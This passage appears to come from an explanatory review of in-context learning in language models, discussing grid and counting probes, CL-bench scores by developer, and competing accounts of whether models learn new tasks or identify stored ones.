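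The models could use the map when they continued the walk immediately. When the walk was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, they often failed to name a valid neighbour. They represented the map about equally well in both conditions, so a poorer map can't explain the failure.

In a second test, the prompt also gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. All four models did poorly, and even the better results, on the 4 × 4 grid, were only about 40%. Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, with some models exceeding 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The words' representations reflected the grid less accurately within the examples of the rule than during the walk.

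Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models had some success when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the coordinates were stated, both Gemini models were nearly perfect. Removing the reasoning consistently made the larger Gemini model worse but sometimes made the smaller one better, so written reasoning doesn't help every model. These models date from 2025, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by July 2026.

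This result doesn't fully support either side of the early dispute. The language models built a map that was absent from their training, so they did more than identify a stored task. But they often couldn't apply what they had extracted from the examples to a new query, which a small transformer trained on regression can do. The difference may come from training. In a regression experiment, the network has to use the examples in every training sequence the same way it does in the test, while a reader of ordinary text rarely has to infer a map from a list of words and then apply a separate rule to it.

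Counting shows a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it answers. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained. The models typically counted correctly up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The median length at failure was 50 items, and no model counted correctly beyond 627. In six open models, they also estimated the count from the internal states. Past the point of failure, the estimate from an early layer still rose with the true count, while the estimate from the last layer fell.

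Turning reasoning on did not change the median limit across 77 models that allow both settings. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help only if a model can link them to something it can find again, which it cannot do when the items are identical. Counting differs from learning from labelled examples, and none of the early-layer estimates was exact past the limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models learn new tasks. It does make it less likely that the gap in the grid experiment is specific to grids.

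### CL-bench

The grid and counting tests are deliberately artificial. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test learning from realistic documents. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, with an average input of about 10,400 tokens. Experts invented material, altered existing material or chose obscure and recent sources. A task might require a model to decide a case under the laws of a fictional country, or to operate a drone with an unfamiliar manual. Without the context, the tested model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

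Of the ten models in the original comparison, GPT-5.1 scored highest at 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. Later models have scored only slightly higher. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results, ranked GPT-5.4 first in May 2026. The July figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Hy3 come from Tencent's own comparison, as reported in 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), a Chinese article on the release of Hy3.

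| Developer | Original comparison | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 23.7% | GPT-5.4: 27.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 21.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 24.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 15.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 20.8% |
| Tencent | HY 2.0: 17.2% | Hy3: 23.8% |

Each developer gained between about 4 and 7 percentage points. Tencent, which helped create the benchmark, gained the most. Newer versions don't always do better. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below GPT-5.1. We also can't tell from mid-2026 scores how well the models of December 2026 learn from a context.

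The low percentages partly reflect strict scoring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *CL-bench* that a task counts as solved only if the response meets every requirement on its checklist, which has 16.6 requirements on average. If a model met each requirement with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in about 25% of cases (0.92^16.6). Failures tend to cluster in practice, so the true rate per requirement is probably lower. Still, a model that scores 24% could have learned most of what it needed from the context.

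Some failures also have little to do with learning. Among GPT-5.1's failed responses, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something in it and 35% broke formatting instructions, and many did more than one of these. Scores fell as the input got longer. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

In the part of CL-bench most like the experiments in earlier sections, models must find patterns in data or work within a simulated environment. The ten models averaged about 12% there, compared with 17–19% in the categories where the context states the knowledge or rules outright. This suggests that inferring a rule is harder for models than applying one they have read. But scores varied within the category. GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks on experimental data, more than its overall score, and 17% of those on observational data.

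Dou and colleagues distinguish what CL-bench tests from in-context learning in the usual sense. The benchmark gives the model new knowledge, but the model already has the reasoning skills. Deciding a case under a fictional law, for example, can use the same skill as deciding one under a real law. The results show that models can take in new facts but often fail to apply them correctly. They therefore can't show whether a model learned a new task or applied a familiar one to new material.

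### The case for a shared mechanism

One reading of this evidence is that training on text is accidental meta-training, because learning from the context helps a model predict the text's recurring patterns, which are too numerous for it to store. As this reading predicts, removing parallel structures reduced in-context learning far more than removing text at random. Some in-context abilities also appeared suddenly in Pythia, and transplanting attention patterns transferred most of one ability. Both findings resemble what happens in small transformers.

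Similar behaviour can have different causes, though, and this view is more convincing for finding and copying earlier items than for learning a rule. The model trained without credit for copying counts against any version of the view in which induction heads must form first, but it counts less against the broader claim that varied, recurring patterns favour in-context learning over memorisation.

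An experiment could test the broader claim by varying how many kinds of pattern a model is trained on while keeping the amount of text, its difficulty and the model's size the same. If the ability to learn arbitrary new rules did not depend on the number of kinds, the comparison with task diversity would lose its main support. The case for a shared mechanism would also be weaker if the directions that small networks use for new tasks had no counterpart in large ones, even when both had learned the same rule.

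### The case for task identification

Pretraining covers so much that almost any test may contain something familiar. The small effect of random labels is easiest to explain if the examples mostly indicate which task to do. The persona experiment and the movement of ordinary word tasks towards their task vectors also fit this explanation. So does the difficulty of using a new map, since a model that relies mainly on stored procedures would need a stored procedure that takes such a map as input.

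The strict form of this account is wrong for large models, which can learn consistent labels with no prior connection to the classes. Even in medium-sized models, the representations of words change to match an arbitrary grid. In a weaker version, models combine stored procedures, such as comparing texts or following stated rules, and use the context only to choose the procedures and supply their inputs. CL-bench is compatible with this version.

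Task identification is hard to test because nobody has a list of the stored procedures. If one can add a procedure to the list whenever a model passes a test, no result can contradict the account. A fair test would fix the list in advance, then give the model rules drawn from a distribution too large to store and too irregular to build from the listed parts. If accuracy kept rising with more examples and approached that of the generalising predictor for those rules, task identification could not explain it. Randomly assigning many labels to unfamiliar items comes close to such a test, but a model can solve it by looking up and copying labels. A stronger test would require the model to infer a relation that applies to items it hasn't seen.

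### The case for a mixture

The results fit together most easily if language models use both task recognition and task learning. Jane Pan and colleagues found that the two respond differently to model size and the number of examples, which suggests that they are separate processes. The deletions by Yan and colleagues show that one small network can keep them largely separate. During pretraining, the OLMo 3 models switched repeatedly between following reversed labels and giving the memorised answer, as if two strategies were available throughout and their relative strength kept changing.

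A mixture of identifying familiar tasks and learning new ones in context can also explain why the studies disagree. When film reviews have random labels, the task is still familiar, so the model only needs to identify it. When meaningless symbols consistently replace the labels, identification helps less. Applying a familiar rule to a new map requires both processes, and a failure to connect them could produce the result Lepori and colleagues observed, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

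An account with two strategies can fit almost any result after the fact, so its proponents have to predict which prompts will use which strategy. The most informative experiment would repeat the deletions in a large pretrained model. If removing the directions for familiar tasks damaged the learning of arbitrary new rules as much as it damaged performance on the familiar tasks, and no other directions affected only the new rules, there would be little reason to posit two strategies. The same would be true if performance on familiar tasks and on new rules always rose and fell together across models, stages of training and numbers of examples. Jane Pan's results already suggest that the two do not always change together as model size and the number of examples increase, but they come from models of 2023 and from classification tasks, where the difference between recognising and learning is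 easiest to define.
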